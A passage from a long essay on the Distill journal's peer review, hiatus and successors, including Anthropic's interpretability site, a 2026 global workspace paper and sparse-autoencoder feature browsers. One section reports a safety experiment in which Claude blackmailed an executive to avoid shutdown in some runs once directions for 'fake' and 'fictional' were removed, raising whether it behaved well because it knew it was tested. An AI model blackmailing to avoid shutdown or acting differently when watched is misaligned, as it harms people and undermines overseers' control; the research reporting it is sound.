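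Distill's front page now describes it as "a scientific journal which operated 2016-2021". The dates include the months when it ran informally before its launch. The page still advertises the $10,000 prizes.

### How an article got in

To submit an article, an author created a GitHub repository, which could stay private during review, and emailed the editors. According to Distill, an editor took about one to four weeks to judge whether the submission was a fit. Peer review took another one to three months, depending heavily on how quickly the authors responded. The editor picked outside reviewers whose perspectives the article needed. Reviewers raised their points as GitHub issues, the discussion threads programmers normally use to report bugs.

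Reviews of accepted articles became public, while rejected authors could choose whether to share theirs. After publication, readers could open new issues, and if an author ignored a significant one, the journal could display it in the article's margin. This would have suited a catalogue well. A note beside neuron 359 in the 2020 overview could have pointed readers to Gorton's correction, but it came three years after the hiatus began.

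Distill also gave reviewers a worksheet with eleven questions to score from 1 to 5. Five covered communication, including the style of the diagrams and how readable the article was given the difficulty of its topic. Another five covered scientific integrity, such as whether the article evaluated its own limitations and how easily somebody could replicate or falsify the results. The last was about the significance of the contribution, which reviewers were asked to judge relative to the article's length, so a short piece on a narrow subject could do well.

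The worksheet suits an article with one argument. A reviewer of the overview of 1,056 neurons would have had to give a single score for whether its claims were well supported, and the right score would be unclear if 900 labels were correct and 156 were wrong.

At first, Distill's editors coached authors through the writing and diagrams as well as reviewing their work, because they knew that most researchers lacked some of the necessary skills, especially in design. In 2021 the editors recalled spending more than 50 hours on some early articles, in line with the estimate in Distill's 2018 update. That update also changed the policy so that editors would judge complete submissions as they stood. In practice they kept helping authors, though less than before.

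The researcher Sam Greydanus and Olah wrote *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), an article on how programs learn to predict future rewards. Greydanus said that he reread a textbook, watched a lecture course and deleted his whole draft a couple of times while working on it. He estimated that the writing took about twice as long as for a conference paper, and advised others to expect the review to take about twice as long too. He was glad he had done it, and he credited the editors with teaching him how to make the article work.

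### Forty-three items, half with a founder's name

The following counts come from ML Anthology's *Distill 2016* page and the matching pages for 2017 through 2021. This index excludes the editors' own notices and includes the opening page of each thread as an item.

| Year | Items | Olah or Carter among the authors | Of these, in the Circuits thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2017 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
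| 2018 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| 2021 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 22 | 10 |

The count covers only the two founders, so the number of items with any editor as an author may be higher.

Distill did not stop because it ran out of articles, since it published more than four times as many items in 2020 as in 2018. In June 2018, Kent Anderson had written on The Scholarly Kitchen that momentum was not growing, which was fair at the time because only one paper had come out so far that year.

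Distill's founders contributed to eight of the twelve items published through 2018, but to only four of the 21 published from 2019 on outside the Circuits thread. Most of the journal was therefore becoming less dependent on them, while Olah was an author of every item in the Circuits thread, which catalogued InceptionV1.

More articles also meant more work for the volunteer editors. Seven of the items from 2020 had no founder among their authors. At 50 hours each, editing them would have taken 350 hours, or almost nine full-time weeks. This is only an illustration, because the editors were giving less help by then.

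### Would a committee count it?

The editors began their statement by saying they no longer believed the theory on which they had founded the journal. In 2018 they still thought that Distill served the community mainly by making unusual kinds of research legitimate. By 2021 they thought that more liberal institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while more conservative ones ignored it even when a journal published it.

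This is an impression, though it comes from people who had spent years talking to authors. The statement cites no survey of hiring committees and gives no example of an author whose Distill article did or didn't help. A proper test would have the same committee judge two similar pieces of work, one published in the journal and one on a personal website.

Sorting institutions into liberal and conservative also leaves out the ones in between. Some committee members may admire an interactive article on a CV but have to justify it to a sceptical dean, and a DOI and peer review could help them do that. The editors give no evidence that such cases were rare, though they may well be right.

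Their second claim was that few people wrote Distill-style articles mainly because the articles took so much effort and required an unusual combination of scientific and design skill, not because there was no venue for them. The evidence for this claim is much better than for the first. Distill told authors to expect more than 100 hours of work, editors recorded the additional hours they spent, and Greydanus found the process slow even with expert help.

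However, a venue can be useful even if publishing in it takes a lot of work. Some authors may have been willing to spend 100 hours only because they would get a publication.

The hiatus statement doesn't include the number of articles submitted, which would also be useful to know. Distill warned that it had to reject many, including good ones that other journals might publish. If finished articles were piling up at the journal, the editors' time was a bottleneck too, and the problem was partly staffing.

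### Helping authors and judging them

Mentoring through a journal started too late. By the time an article reached the editors, its foundations were already set, and the best advice would have been to do something else months earlier. Editors also had to offer help to whoever submitted, whereas a good mentor would choose a few people with similar interests.

An editor who had championed an author for weeks still had to accept or reject the article. The editors had called this dual role "paralyzing" in 2018, and dropping the mentorship policy didn't end the problem. There is little reason to doubt their account of their own experience, but the conflict may have been avoidable. Universities face the same conflict with doctoral theses, and many separate the supervisor from the examiners. One Distill editor could have mentored an author while another made the decision.

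Distill's editors had considered becoming co-authors of articles they mentored, and they sometimes helped so much that authors offered. Co-authorship would have been fair for tens of hours of work, but the journal would then have published another article with an editor's name on it, even if someone else had made the decision to publish. Any solution to the conflict between mentoring and judging worsened the complaint that Distill published its editors' own work.

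Some critics complained that the journal existed to promote its editors. The editors answered that few people cared about interactive articles, so the same people wrote and edited them, and that each article an editor wrote was a gift of a lot of work to readers. They had held back several of their own articles, which they considered valuable, because of how publishing them would look. They suspected that for every critic there were many silent but happy readers.

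Readers may well have been happy, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because someone who enjoys Goh's article on momentum can't know whether Distill turned away an equally good article by an outsider. The editors described their own share of the output as "non-trivial", but it was about half.

Self-publication removes the suspicion of bias, since nobody expects authors to be impartial about their own websites. It also removes independent judgement, but the editors had already concluded that such judgement did little for authors' careers.

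Anderson wanted Distill to become more like other journals, while Stephen Downes, on downes.ca, wanted scholarly publications to change instead. The editors ended up closer to Downes, but he had defended Distill as it was, and they had come to think that being a journal was the problem.

### The case against peer review

The editors conceded a good deal to peer review before arguing that most papers could do without a journal. In their view, it can

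- protect people from misinformation and from results that nobody can reproduce,
- save researchers time by filtering out papers that aren't worth reading,
- give feedback to junior researchers who have no other source of it,
- push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism,
- and, when neither side knows the other's name, make decisions fairer.

They objected that journals achieve these things inefficiently and place an enormous burden on everyone involved. Misinformation about COVID is dangerous, but most papers have few readers, largely the same people who would review them. They also doubted that reviewers catch many errors.

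An anonymous reviewer found two non-trivial errors in Goh's Distill article, which gives some reason to question that last doubt. One article isn't enough to establish how often reviewers succeed, but the editors cited no evidence to support the doubt.

The editors' better argument was about incentives. In formal review, authors care most about the outcome but have the least control over it, while overworked reviewers have no reason to hurry. When authors ask colleagues for comments, they run the process themselves, and the colleagues focus on helping because they aren't deciding whether to publish. The editors found this kind of review faster and more constructive.

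Informal review works best for people who have the right colleagues. A researcher at Google Brain or OpenAI could ask several experts over lunch, whereas a student at a small university might not know any. The editors conceded that formal review has value for junior researchers and outsiders, who are also the people informal review serves worst. They said they wanted to pursue fairness and feedback by more effective means, but they didn't describe any.

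Distill's editors also did not explain what would replace the journal's review as a filter. Authors who publish on their own websites avoid the months that review took, but each reader then has to decide whether the article is worth an hour. In 2017, Olah and Carter had called this problem "noise" and listed it as a form of research debt.

The editors concluded from their experience with discussion articles that reviewers will spend "orders of magnitude" more energy when a paper matters to the community and their review counts as a contribution of its own. In 2019, for example, Distill published a discussion of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", a much-debated paper on inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The paper claimed that these alterations work because networks rely on real, useful patterns that people don't notice. The discussion included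 six comments and the original authors' responses, and it credited twelve people.

Taken literally, this means at least a hundred times as much energy. If an ordinary review takes five hours, a commentator would have spent at least 500, or about three months of full-time work. Ten times as much is easier to believe and would still be impressive. Commentators also got their names on a publication, so the discussion supports the editors' more general point that people put more work into reviews that earn them credit.

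But the editors had chosen a paper that people were already arguing about. The Circuits thread also invited experts to publish criticism, and none of the promised commentary appeared. Few researchers have a stake in whether a particular neuron detects cats or whiskers. A system that reviews only controversial work would leave most of a catalogue unreviewed, even if thousands of later claims depended on that catalogue.

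### Burnout, and the fear of doing harm

Several volunteers burned out, and the editors thought Distill's structure was partly to blame. They named conflicting goals as one of the biggest risk factors. They wanted to mentor people but had to reject them, and they wanted to write beautiful articles while also running an independent venue. Another risk factor was that their standards were unachievable. Fifty hours of invisible work on someone else's article was comparable to writing a short one of their own, and they never settled how much they owed each author.

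The editors observed their burnout but inferred its cause. A simpler explanation is that they had a second, unpaid job. Paying editors would have been an obvious remedy, but the statement doesn't mention it. If Distill had published twelve articles by outsiders each year, and each had needed 50 hours of editing, paying editors $100 an hour would have cost $60,000 a year. The original prize fund of $125,000 would have covered two years. It would have been hard to find somebody with the right skills who wanted the job. Payment might have kept the workload from exhausting people, though it wouldn't have made it any more pleasant to reject an author after weeks of helping them.

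The editors considered handing the journal over to others and decided against it. They felt protective of its "weird and idiosyncratic vision" and preferred to preserve Distill rather than dilute it with weaker editing.

The editors also worried that a half-hearted Distill could do harm. Their review had become slower and more like a typical journal's, so it might no longer be worth authors' time. People cited Distill as proof of what journals could do, though its editors no longer believed in the model. Its existence might also have discouraged others from starting something similar or better.

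Later events offer a rough test of the last worry. Almost four years after the hiatus began, Hamidah Oderinwale, writing for the Topos Institute, a research organization, noted that Distill still had no successor. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) blames the resources the articles require and a lack of academic rewards. Perhaps Distill had not been holding anyone back. But the editors never quite closed it, and a famous journal on hiatus may deter new ones almost as much as an active one.

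### Proposals for a cheaper Distill

Oderinwale regards Distill as an early "cognitive compiler", her term for tools that make technical research understandable to more people. She thinks each article needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. The team did excellent work but didn't make its methods easy enough for others to copy.

Her main proposal is to reuse the parts of interactive articles. An author who mentions t-SNE could embed an existing interactive figure about it as easily as they could cite a paper. This is technically feasible because research papers increasingly come as web pages as well as PDFs. If a figure takes 40 hours to build and 20 authors use it, that is two hours of work per author.

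This could work well for standard methods that many papers use. It would have helped Goh much less, because his figures presented a new way of looking at momentum, and building them showed him gaps in his understanding. Reuse is far easier in a catalogue, because one design can serve thousands of neurons, each with its own picture, dataset examples and weights.

She also suggests that readers could improve explanations together, as they do on Wikipedia or on nLab, a wiki for mathematics, physics and philosophy. But most papers on alphaXiv, a website for commenting on research papers, have no comments, and she accepts that an easier interface won't necessarily bring more contributions. The silence in the Circuits thread also suggests this.

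Oderinwale's remaining proposals are about credit. Funders could support explanatory work, a shared publisher could register DOIs for small projects, and universities could consider reuse and online mentions as well as citations. Distill's editors came to think that a journal couldn't change how institutions judge such work. Oderinwale wants to change the institutions' criteria directly, so the two positions are compatible, but her plan depends on the people Distill found hardest to persuade.

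### Has the bottleneck moved?

The developer, one of the three specialists on Oderinwale's list, may now be easier to replace. AI systems can write the code for a slider or a small simulation from a description in plain English, so a scientist who can't program web pages no longer needs a developer for every figure.

How much time this saves depends on how much of the work was programming, which neither Distill nor Greydanus reported. If it was 40 of the 100 hours, the author would still need 60 hours even if an AI system did all the programming instantly. Greydanus spent much of his time on background reading, whiteboard work and drafts that he threw away. Faster programming would help with the drafts, because an author who can try a figure in ten minutes will be more willing to discard it, but somebody still has to notice that the explanation isn't working.

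Somebody also has to check the figures, because one can look polished and respond smoothly while computing the wrong thing. Goh knew his subject thoroughly and still needed a reader to spot an off-by-one error in an equation. An author who doesn't understand the code a machine wrote for a simulation is less able than Goh to find such a mistake, and so are most readers.

If the time savings are real, they could matter most for research with few readers. A paper with five readers can't justify the hours that a Distill article takes, but it might justify ten hours. Many more results would then be worth explaining interactively. Readers would have more explanations to choose between, so the filtering that the editors were willing to give up in 2021 would be more valuable. The main constraint may now be checking the figures rather than building them.

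No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured any of this. Oderinwale called for data on how long people spend with explanations and how much better they understand the subject afterwards, but she gave no figures. A useful experiment would ask authors to explain the same result with and without an AI system, record their hours, have experts count the errors, and test what readers learned. Reports of how quickly someone produced a working figure would measure only the time spent.

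Easier programming would help a catalogue of neurons less, because much of the work is in checking the labels. Cammarata's team spent most of its effort on curve detectors testing whether the neurons really detected curves.

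## What replaced the journal for interpretability work?

In December 2021, five months after Distill announced its hiatus, the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, began publishing on its own website. The team named the site after Distill's Circuits thread and had a similar aim: to turn transformers, the networks behind modern language models, back into programs that people can understand. By 2024 both of Distill's founders, Olah and Carter, were on the team.

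On the home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team writes that interpretability research benefits a lot from interactive articles, and gives the Activation Atlas as a striking example. The team would previously have submitted such work to Distill, but with the journal on hiatus, it followed the example of the researcher David Ha, who made a website for each project.

### One project, one website

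The team's example of Ha's approach is *World Models*, which he published with Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2018. They built a program that learns to predict what a simple video game will show next, then trained a second, much smaller program inside those predictions instead of the real game. Readers could play the predicted game on the website and see how closely it resembled the original.

Ha and Schmidhuber also presented the work as an ordinary conference paper, so they didn't have to rely on the website for academic credit. They thanked Distill's editors for feedback and for the use of the journal's web technology.

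A site like this is finished when its project ends. Anthropic's team used its site more like a periodical and had listed twenty items on it by March 2024. Five came out in the first month: a long paper on the mathematics of transformers, a set of exercises, some videos and two items about research tools.

### What stayed and what changed

The new thread kept Distill's web format, interactive figures and long illustrated papers. It differed mainly in who published the work and how finished the work had to be.

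| | Circuits thread in Distill | Transformer Circuits Thread |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | a journal | the authors' employer |
| Who decides what appears | earlier authors, or an uninvolved editor if they disagree | the company's own team |
| Outside comments | promised but never published | invited for some papers |
| Smallest contribution | a short article | a few paragraphs in a collection of updates |

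The old thread's first authors already made most decisions themselves, so losing an independent editor mattered less than it might seem. But the journal also published other people's work. Anthropic's home page mentions possible collaborations with other institutions, though every item listed up to March 2024 describes the team's own work.

The updates are the most obvious departure from a journal. In the April 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, the team asks readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share for a few minutes at a lab meeting. Some notes describe work the team expects to develop, and others make minor points it would probably never turn into a paper. In one note, the team lists its settings for training sparse autoencoders, with results from nine training runs, and says it chose one of the starting values "in an unprincipled way". In another, it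 proposes a new training method, reports that the resulting features looked about as good as the usual ones at first glance, and invites others to take up the problem.

The updates largely solve Distill's problem of high standards holding back early results. People training sparse autoencoders need the kind of detail that authors tend to cut from polished articles. However, a link can take readers straight to one note, so they may miss the request at the top of the page. Anthropic gave a similar warning about the recorded talks it released in 2021. According to Transformer Circuits' *Transformer Circuit Videos*, errors were "very possible", and a later paper had already superseded the first few talks.

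### Figures for the researchers themselves

One of the two tools from the first month was PySvelte. Most machine learning researchers work in Python, but interactive web figures need other programming languages, so researchers tend to build them last, for readers. With PySvelte, a researcher writes a diagram as a component in Svelte, a framework for web interfaces, and can then call it from Python to look at new data. The figure starts as a working tool, as Matuschak would prefer, and after months of use in research takes little extra effort to publish.

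The team has also defended the kind of qualitative evidence such figures provide. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay from March 2024, argues that this evidence may be more central to interpretability than to other fields. Part of the argument is that some patterns are too structured to be an accident of the measurement, even if nobody can explain them yet. Hooke, for example, could tell without a statistical test that the cells he saw in a slice of cork were real.

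This argument works only if readers can see the pattern too. One picture of a curve detector could be a lucky find, but fifty pictures that the researcher did not select are hard to dismiss, and a web page has room for all of them. So the essay gives a good reason to publish many examples, but they still need to be chosen fairly, as with the random sample of 50 neurons in the CLIP article. The argument also applies better to curves than to a claim such as "this feature represents deception", because readers can look at the same examples and disagree about what they have in common.

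### A paper that came with its own critics

Without a journal, Anthropic has had to find other ways to get its work checked. It published comments from outside researchers alongside some of its papers, including *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022, and went further in July 2026 for a paper that was bound to cause arguments.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that Claude has developed something with a function similar to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to the theory, most of the brain's specialized processes run separately and unconsciously. A piece of information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a small shared channel that the other processes can read.

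They found it with a method called the Jacobian lens. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it keeps a list of activations h for each token. The lens for a layer is a matrix J that records how a small change in h would affect the activations at the last layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here t is a position in the text and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average also runs over 1,000 different prompts, which removes whatever is peculiar to any one of them. The model's own output weights W then turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

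scores = W · norm(Jh)

The function "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later. Each direction in this catalogue belongs to a token, so nobody has to label it, but concepts without a one-token name are hard to find.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can account for. Their best evidence is that changing it changes Claude's answers. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens shows "spider" partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, Claude answered 6.

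Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, a shorter post published on 6 July 2026, links to three things that partly do the job of peer review: an open-source version of the method, a Neuronpedia demo that applies it to models anyone can download, and commentaries from three groups of experts Anthropic invited.

### How much the invited comments changed

The first commentary comes from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed the brain theory the paper draws on. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June 2026, while the paper was still changing. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) has their remarks on later findings in italics, so readers can see what happened after they raised a point.

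| Question from Dehaene and Naccache | What Anthropic then found |
|---|---|
| Does a concept enter the J-space all at once, as in the brain? | With ambiguous evidence, early layers represent the ambiguity, and the J-space then settles quickly on one reading |
| Why does it hold about 25 concepts, when human working memory holds three or four? | Many tokens belong to the same idea, which leaves about six ideas in total |
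| Does the model need it to hold something over a delay? | Preliminary results suggest so: without the J-space, the model did worse at linking the first word of a sequence to the last, but only when other words came between them |
| Does the model need it to hold back an obvious answer? | Removing an implied concept, such as France, from the early part of the J-space made failures to avoid naming it about five times as common |

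Many journal reviewers ask for new experiments, but readers seldom see which results came from those requests.

Some of the neuroscientists' doubts remained. They still wanted a test in which an image gets gradually clearer, to see whether the J-space switches on at a threshold. They also listed differences from the brain that no further experiment on Claude would remove: it has no body, no lasting memory of past conversations and little activity when nobody is prompting it. The published paper also says it is unclear whether entry into the J-space resembles the sharp process in the brain.

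Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. But Dehaene and Naccache see many of the ingredients of consciousness in Claude, and they think the supposedly separate problem of subjective experience will dissolve once scientists understand how conscious information is processed.

Dehaene and Naccache's enthusiasm is understandable, since the paper favors their theory, but it also shows the weakness of letting authors choose their commentators. They remark that rival theories offer less concrete guidance on what to look for, and a journal editor might have asked a supporter of one of those rivals to comment. Dehaene was honest in disclosing that he had used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft, but using it was a little awkward for an independent opinion about Claude.

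The second group, from the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, was more reserved about the evidence. It distinguished three claims, the weakest being that some representations are available for report and reasoning. The group thought the paper strongly supported this. A stronger claim is that these representations form one connected stream, and the group saw signs of this but wasn't convinced. The strongest is that the stream works as the theory describes, broadcasting to a set of separate modules. The group did not object to the phrase "global workspace", but it expected many readers to take the paper as proof of something more unified than the experiments established.

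The last commentator, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor. He received an advance draft and tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He reports that the multilingual results replicated and that he had moderate success asking the model to hold a concept in mind. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he thought could be because his team made mistakes or used a weaker model. He was persuaded that models have some kind of working memory, but declined to judge whether it resembles a global workspace. His commentary also appeared on a forum as *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*.

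Nanda's criticism of one safety experiment is the kind a good reviewer would make. In the experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. According to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *No Space Like J-Space*, Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but did so in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed directions such as "fake" and "fictional". Anthropic suggested that Claude had behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested.

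With the same intervention, Claude wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Nanda pointed out that removing these directions may simply stop the model from writing such words, and what a model writes affects what it does next. He still expected a real effect, because Claude had not resorted to blackmail even in the original runs where it didn't mention a test.

### What the uninvited critics said

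The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who was not among the invited commentators, wrote the harshest criticism of the paper, *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, on his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective. His main objection is that the lens picks out whatever the model is disposed to say, so it is unsurprising that the model can report it. He considers a theory that equates consciousness with what a system can report to be unfalsifiable, because no report could contradict it.

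Hoel's objection is stronger against the link to consciousness than against the experiments. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which author Claude named while it went on writing fluent Spanish, and nothing in the definition of the lens guarantees that result. Eleos made a milder version of the same objection, that the directions' wide effect on the network is weak evidence for a shared workspace because the method tends to select influential directions.

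He was equally unimpressed by the result on ambiguous evidence, one of the analyses Anthropic added after Dehaene and Naccache's questions. He thought the change was to be expected, because a model given an ambiguous prompt has to settle on one reading at some point. Someone who read only the official commentary would think the matter was closer to settled.

Hoel also questioned a chart for Sonnet 4.5 in which the layers fall into three sharp blocks, with the workspace in the middle. Someone at Prime Intellect had run a similar analysis on open models and found no such blocks, though Hoel warned that it was not an exact replication. Nanda's chart for Qwen was also less clean, with four or five bands. Gurnee and colleagues note that the transition is more gradual in some models and that measuring only some of the layers exaggerates its sharpness. Their title refers to "language models" in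 general, which is more than this part of the evidence supports.

Hoel thought that the paper would probably never go through peer review, and that research was becoming harder to distinguish from press releases. He also thought the paper was too big for a commentator to answer in full while people were still talking about it. This complaint is fair, since Nanda's comments refer to a figure 88. Journal reviewers get months to read a long paper, but an outside critic who takes that long will have missed most of the audience.

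Publishing this way drew more criticism, and more useful criticism, than most papers get from journal reviewers. But nobody could require Anthropic to narrow the title or wait for another experiment. Readers also have to find Hoel's objections for themselves, whereas Distill could display an unanswered objection in the margin of the article.

### Other places to publish

VISxAI, the workshop that Distill recommended when it stopped publishing, is still running, and its ninth edition is on the 2026 programme of IEEE VIS, the main academic conference on visualization. In its call for submissions, VISxAI (2023) invited "Distill-style" posts, articles in Conlen's language Idyll, and notebooks. A visual introduction to Gaussian processes, which VISxAI lists as an example from 2018, later appeared in Distill.

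The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences, has had a track for blog posts since 2022. Many of the posts explain or re-examine existing papers. Because reviewers assess them, the track comes fairly close to giving the credit for explanation that Olah and Carter wanted. Others have reused Distill's template. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has used versions of it for long technical guides, and there is a package for writing such pages in the programming language R.

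The journal most like Distill is the Journal of Visualization and Interaction, which launched in 2023. It publishes reviews and keeps them online even when it rejects the article, whereas Distill left that choice to the rejected author. Jessica Hullman, a visualization researcher on the new journal's advisory board, welcomed its plan for "living documents" that authors keep updating. She thought some of Distill's articles had probably had more impact than conventional papers on the same topics.

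The interactive part of the *Journal of Visualization and Interaction* has grown slowly. Its *Interactive* category contains five items, one of which explains a theory of when machine learning can be trusted. According to the journal's *Author guidelines*, authors on the traditional track submit a single PDF, while a separate experimental track runs through GitHub. The journal is still active and published Pomerance et al. (2026), *Navigating and Narrating Interactive Flowcharts*, in April 2026. But it covers visualization and human-computer interaction, so a catalogue of neurons would have to interest reviewers as visualization.

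### Authors outside the large laboratories

Researchers outside the large laboratories have gained better access to methods. The Jacobian lens needs one backward pass, a calculation run through the network in reverse, per prompt for each of the thousands of activations in the list. Nanda's team cut the computation by a factor of forty by using 25 prompts instead of 1,000, and found that a coding agent could implement most of the method from the paper. A rough version for a much larger model, made with four prompts, took about an hour on eight high-end processors.

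*J-Space* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face one week after the release, showed the lens working on a small open model from Google. In the spider example, "spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24, while the older method of reading intermediate layers showed the word only after layer 26. The article also reports that in Anthropic's own tests, swapping one country for another gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. This is a useful correction to Anthropic's short post, where the swaps work in every example.

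Outsiders still can't repeat the main experiments on Claude, since its weights are not public. They have also lost a place where their work would appear next to that of the best-known researchers. In an April 2024 update, Anthropic estimated that there were about 50 full-time jobs in this kind of interpretability worldwide, 17 of them on its own team. Because about a third of the field publishes on Anthropic's website, researchers elsewhere depend on the company for attention. The update also summarizes some research by other groups, but Anthropic's staff choose the papers and write the summaries.

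Outsiders would also find it hard to arrange a review like the one in 2026. Dehaene had good reason to spend several weeks on a paper about Claude that used his own theory, but he is unlikely to do the same for a student with an interesting result about a small open model. Distill's editors did spend weeks on little-known authors. The Transformer Circuits Thread has published exercises for learners, but it has no editor who takes drafts from outsiders.

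## How did catalogues move from articles to hosted browsers?

Researchers were putting catalogues on separate websites while Distill was still publishing. In April 2020, a month after *Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with a page for every significant neuron in a small set of image classifiers, including InceptionV1. Distill's co-founder Shan Carter was one of Microscope's three main contributors, and Olah, Cammarata and Goh also helped. Many of the people who built the browser also wrote the articles that linked to it.

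Visitors to Microscope chose a "location" (a part of a network) and a "technique" (a way of looking at it). According to InfoQ (2020), the techniques included feature visualizations, dataset examples, and plots of the neuron's responses to families of synthetic images. These techniques already existed, but Microscope added pre-generated pictures for every neuron and gave each neuron its own web address.

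### A link for every neuron

One of OpenAI's three reasons for building Microscope was speed. The networks and the visualization software were already public, but making the pictures was tedious, and Microscope cut the wait from minutes to seconds. OpenAI credits this quick feedback with the discovery of unexpected features such as the high-low frequency detectors. For example, going through the 1,056 neurons of early vision would take 53 hours at three minutes each, but only 88 minutes at five seconds each.

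Another reason was that systematically visualizing whole networks could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. The last reason was to let readers check claims, and OpenAI gave the example of the claim that the car detector, 4c:447, is built from the wheel and window detectors. In the launch post each neuron's number is a link, so a sceptical reader could open all three and look for cars, wheels and windows. Without the links, the reader would have had to install the software and load the right network first.

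Loading the right network was harder than it sounds. OpenAI joked that people discussing InceptionV1 first had to establish which of its five versions they meant, and Gorton ran into the same problem. A link to a hosted browser removes that ambiguity. It is less useful for checking a claim that one neuron is "built from" others, because that is a claim about weights, and none of the techniques InfoQ lists displays the weights between two neurons. To see those weights, a reader still needed something like the clickable weights in the early vision overview.

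### More features than any article could print

Microscope catalogued neurons, so the number of pages it needed depended on the size of the networks. Sparse autoencoders removed that limit. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained them on a tiny language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They called each resulting list of features a dictionary. The smallest had 512 features, as many as the layer had neurons, and the largest had 131,072.

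The article examines four features closely because they are easy to test: Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). The rest are in the browser, which covers all the features of 90 dictionaries and has a search function. A second view takes 25 sample texts and lists every feature active on each word. A third is a map of 4,608 features made with UMAP, the algorithm behind the Activation Atlas. Unlike a cell of the Atlas, each point on this map has a permanent number within its dictionary.

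Even the smaller dictionaries are too long to print. At one page per feature, the dictionary that the article mostly discusses, which has 4,096 features, would fill eight 500-page books. The largest would fill 262.

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. They trained three dictionaries on activations from halfway through the model. Many of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

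| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Remaining (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The headline figure of 34 million is therefore about three times the number of usable entries. Some of the "dead" features may just be very rare, since a concept that comes up once in fifty million tokens would probably not appear in a sample of ten million.

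The entries in the three dictionaries also overlap. Feature 1M/887839 responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge, while 34M/31164353 responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge alone. As with the Activation Atlas grid, a finer division gives more specific entries, and it isn't obvious whether the broader or the more specific entry belongs in a reference work.

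In the article, Templeton and colleagues show a few examples for each feature, drawn from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly. Clicking the feature's number opens a larger set, which the team sampled at random. The strongest examples illustrate the feature quickly, and the random ones let readers check whether those examples are typical.

About two weeks after Anthropic, OpenAI announced a similar result with 16 million features for GPT-4, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. At these sizes people can't read all the entries, let alone write them. One person spending a minute on each of the 11.7 million remaining features in the 34M dictionary would need about 98 years of full-time work.

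### What is on a feature page?

The entry for A/1/3450, the Arabic script feature from the one-layer model, shows what the pages contain. In its name, A stands for the network, 1 for the dictionary and 3450 for the feature. (The team also trained a network B, identical except for its random starting point.)

The page mainly contains examples at different levels of activation, which matter because the feature behaves differently when it is barely active. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share falls to 25% among the weakest activations and rises to 98% above an activation of 5. A page with only the top twenty examples would suggest that the feature responds only to Arabic. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this objection to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature".

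Next comes the effect on the model's output, where a feature raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. For a one-layer model, the effect on the score of a token w is roughly

f × (d · u_w)

where f is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and u_w describes how the rest of the network converts a direction into a score for w. For A/1/3450, most tokens cluster around zero, and a small separate group at the high end consists of Arabic characters and pieces of them. The autoencoder never saw the model's output during its training, so this agreement is good evidence that the feature is more than a pattern in the data.

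The formula is an approximation, so the page also shows the results of a direct test. The team set the feature to zero, ran the rest of the model, and underlined each token whose prediction got better or worse. Without the feature, the model was worse at predicting Arabic text. Readers can inspect the underlined examples themselves, while most papers give them less evidence to check for a causal claim.

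No single page can fully explain how the model handles Arabic. Feature 3450 is inactive on some examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and another feature, A/1/3134, is active in exactly those places. A third, A/1/3399, covers the first half of characters that the model splits into two tokens. Someone who read only the page for 3450 might conclude that the model misses part of the language. This is why feature browsers need links between neighbouring features, and why a view of all the features active on one text is so useful.

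Examining single neurons would not have revealed the feature. The neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and Arabic is a small part of that mixture. Bricken and colleagues found a close counterpart in network B, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two features' activations. This is modest evidence for universality, since the two networks differ only in their random starting points.

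### Descriptions written by other models

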